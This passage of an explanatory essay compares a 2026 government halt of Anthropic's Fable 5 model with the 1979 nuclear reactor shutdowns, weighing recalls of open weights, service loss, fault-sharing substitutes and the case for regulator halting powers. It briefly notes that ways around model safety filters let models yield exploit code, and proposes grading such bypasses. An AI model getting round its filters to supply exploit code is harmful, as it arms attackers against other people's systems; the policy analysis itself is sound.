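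A developer that publishes its weights loses this control. Anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and fine-tune them into new models. An order can make the developer stop offering downloads, and sites such as Hugging Face can remove their copies, but these steps don't disable the copies people already have. An open licence does not exempt a systemic-risk model from the EU's safety duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission could therefore have a clear legal case for recalling such a model even though nobody could carry out the recall.

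A recall might still stop most of the use. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's use takes place on downloaded copies, and people stop using four-fifths of those copies when told about the fault. Only 6 per cent of the original use would continue. But if the fault makes the model useful to criminals, they probably account for some of that remaining use. A recall would work better against a fault that harms the users themselves, because they would want to stop.

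Regulators would also struggle to find every descendant, because no one has a complete list of the models fine-tuned from a public set of weights. Developers can reliably stop a fault in this kind of family only before release.

### Who would lose service?

In 1979 the main practical argument against a shutdown was that it would reduce the electricity supply. With AI, the equivalent concern is that a halt would disrupt the businesses and public services that have built a model into their work. Fable 5 was a mild test of this because it had been available for only three days, and Opus 4.8 could take over much of its work.

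The halt still caused trouble for companies that had built Fable 5 into sales systems, coding tools or automated workflows, sometimes through settings that automatically chose the latest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to find every such link and to check their contracts and validation rules before sending work to a substitute. A substitute that gives slightly different answers can break a system tested with the original model. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, raised the question of technological sovereignty and said that customers in Britain had also lost access, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026).

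A closed reactor's generating capacity is lost until it restarts, but a developer that halts one AI model can run another on the same computers. A shortage begins when a halt covers all of a developer's models. Suppose three developers handle 40, 30 and 30 per cent of all use, and each could handle 15 per cent more than it does. If the largest has to stop, the other two can absorb only 9 of its 40 percentage points, or less than a quarter. Cloud companies could rent the idle computers to its rivals, but customers would still have to adapt their systems to the rivals' models.

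The replacement also has to be free of the fault. Duke's coal plants had no pressurizer relief valve that could stick. A developer's natural substitute for a halted model is its own previous model, which may share the same training pipeline. Anthropic found in testing that Opus 4.8, the substitute for Fable 5, could produce the exploit code that had caused the concern. A hospital or bank that wants protection against a halt would need a tested alternative from another developer, and even rivals' models share some errors.

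### Should a government have this power?

Competition is a good reason to give a regulator the power to halt a model family. A company that pauses alone bears the whole cost while its rivals carry on, and it has to decide when to resume under pressure from investors and customers. A regulator can apply the same test to every developer. It can also combine evidence from several companies that would not see one another's incident records.

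Even Anthropic, which had such a power used against it in June, wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the letter arrived, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism.

Favouritism is a serious concern. When the Commerce Department acted, Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of hostility, but the letter and its reasons were secret, so outsiders had little evidence by which to judge. The NRC's orders were easier to defend because anyone could read the engineering argument and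 compare the seven reactors with the ones that kept running.

The standard of proof is another difficulty. Anthropic argued that no developer can make its filters perfect, so if one narrow way around them justified a recall, hardly any new model could stay on the market. That is a persuasive objection to the June order but a weaker one to halts in general, because a law could require evidence that the fault gives users a dangerous ability they could not easily get elsewhere. Anthropic and several partners have proposed grading ways around filters by how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easily others could find them.

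A halting power might also discourage people from looking for faults. A Babcock and Wilcox engineer wanted to avoid telling the NRC that some analyses were missing, partly for fear of a shutdown. Amazon's researchers found a weakness in a partner's product, which was no longer available three days after its launch. The next team to find a weakness may be more cautious about whom it tells. Requiring companies to report incidents would help, but it cannot make them run tests whose results they would rather not know.

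Critics of the June halt also argued that it gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. The halt lasted only nineteen days, so the effect was probably small, but a halt of several months could push users towards models that no US or European regulator can switch off. This argument is weaker when the fault is severe, such as when a model is likely to break into other people's systems.
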